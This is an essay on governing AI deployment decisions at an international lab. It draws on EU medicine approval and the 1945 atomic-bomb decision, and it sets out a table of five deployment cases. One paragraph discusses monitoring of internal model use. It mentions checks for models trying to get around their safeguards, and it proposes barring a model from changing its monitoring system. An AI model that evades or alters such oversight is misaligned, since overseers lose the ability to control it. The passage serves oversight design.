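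The Commission almost always follows the committee, and it must give detailed reasons when it doesn't. The best-known exception is Orphacol, a treatment for a rare genetic fault that keeps people from making bile normally. The committee recommended it in 2010, the Commission refused it in 2012, and the EU's General Court annulled the refusal in 2013. The Commission then authorized it. This record could mean that the political step adds little or that the committee takes care to recommend what governments will accept, and an observer can't tell which from the outcomes.

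Leqembi, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, shows how much judgement the scientific step involves. It slows the decline a little but can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. In July 2024 the committee advised against it, then in November recommended it for a narrower group of patients at lower risk of these side effects. The Commission asked the committee to look at new safety information, the member governments could not agree, and the approval came 152 days after the November opinion, more than twice the normal limit. Experts and governments both found it difficult to decide whether a small benefit justified a serious risk, even though nobody had made a procedural mistake.

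For an AI lab, the most useful feature of the system may be that the company that makes a medicine can't certify it. In the middle position, the lab's management both builds the model and certifies it, as if the drug company wrote the committee's opinion. The council's own evaluators should therefore sign the certificate, based on evidence that management supplies. A certificate for a model also covers less of what can go wrong than one for a medicine, because a medicine has a stated disease and dose, whereas people will use a general-purpose model for things that nobody tested.

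### The Interim Committee of 1945

Supporters of political control can point to the atomic bomb, whose makers did not decide its use. In May 1945 the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise President Truman on atomic policy. Its members were officials, a businessman and three leading administrators of wartime science. Four physicists from the bomb project, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the committee but were not members. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

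James Franck and colleagues at the project's laboratory in Chicago objected, and on 11 June they proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. The four physicists answered that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised. The committee kept its recommendation, although one member, Ralph Bard of the Navy, later argued for a warning.

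The case supports the view that knowing how to build a weapon doesn't qualify someone to decide its use. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a political decision represents the people affected. The committee met in secret, no voter knew that the bomb existed, and the people of Hiroshima had no say. The physicists also influenced the decision, because their answer removed the main alternative.

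The political decision was broad. The order of 25 July directed the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman made no new decision before the second bomb fell on Nagasaki on 9 August. The next day he ruled that no more were to be dropped without his express authority. A council that approves "deployment" of a model in general terms could lose control in the same way, so it should specify the model, the users and an end date.

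Under a 1943 agreement, Britain and the United States also each needed the other's consent to use the atomic bomb against another country. Britain consented on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first bomb test. The agreement is the closest precedent for a partner's veto over deployment, but Britain, by then very much the junior partner, never exercised that veto.

### Five deployments

The three positions give different answers for the example lab.

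| Deployment | Political position | Managerial position | Middle position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the lab, for AI research | Council approves each new kind of use | Staff decide | Council lists permitted uses, evaluators check them |
| Minor update | Council approves, or delegates expressly | Staff decide | Staff release it and report, unless it fails a test |
| One member's armed forces | Council votes | Director treats the ministry as a customer | Council sets permitted uses, director checks compliance |
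| Worldwide access on the lab's computers | Council votes on each stage | Director widens access in stages | Council sets conditions, evaluators certify each stage |
| Publishing the weights | Council votes | Director decides after tests | Council sets a limit on ability, evaluators certify |

For AI research inside the lab, the middle position is the best of the three, but it depends on monitoring. Jain said that OpenAI has an extremely high bar for models it ships to users, which implies a lower bar for models it uses itself. Yet a model that speeds up AI research affects outsiders through the models it helps to build. According to thezvi, OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with access to tools, and Apollo Research will check whether any model has tried to get around its safeguards during such use. The lab's council could allow a model to write code and run experiments but forbid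 it to change the monitoring system. The council should vote again when a model reaches a new level of skill at AI research, because the earlier permission was based on a less capable model.

Staff should decide on minor updates, and the rules for medicines are a good guide. A company may make the smallest changes to an authorized medicine and report them within a year. It must announce slightly larger changes and wait 30 days for an objection, and it needs approval for major ones. A lab would want shorter periods, and it should compare each update with the version the evaluators certified, not with the previous one. If each update may raise the model's success at hacking by 3 percent, twenty updates that look unimportant individually could raise it by 81 percent (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81).

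Access for one member's armed forces is the clearest political decision of the five, because it can change the balance of power between members. At present a company can set limits by contract. OpenAI's contracts with the American defence department forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company says its role is to inform such decisions, not to make them alone. The middle position works badly here because a director can't check compliance without seeing what the ministry asks the model, and no ministry will want the staff of eight other countries to read that. The council should therefore vote on each request, without the government that made it. If six votes are still necessary, any three of the other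 eight governments could block a request.

If access is worldwide, management can make most of the decisions once the council has set the conditions. The council should decide which countries to exclude and how much misuse is tolerable. The evaluators can then certify each stage as the number of users grows. A vote at every stage would add delay, and the governments would learn little from it that the evaluators couldn't tell them. The council's approval would not bind other regulators, so if the lab sold access in the EU, the Commission might still restrict a model that all nine governments had accepted.

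Publishing the weights of the lab's best models is irreversible, so it should require a council vote. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that a European lab start by publishing its models, switch to licensing the weights to qualified firms when publication becomes too dangerous, and run the models only on its own computers when licensing also becomes too dangerous. The council should treat a licence as a release too, because licensed weights can be stolen. If each of 20 firms has a 2 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 33 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰). The director has a good argument for making the decision herself only when the model is small. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, the lab's version adds little danger, and the council could let her publish it once the evaluators confirm the comparison.
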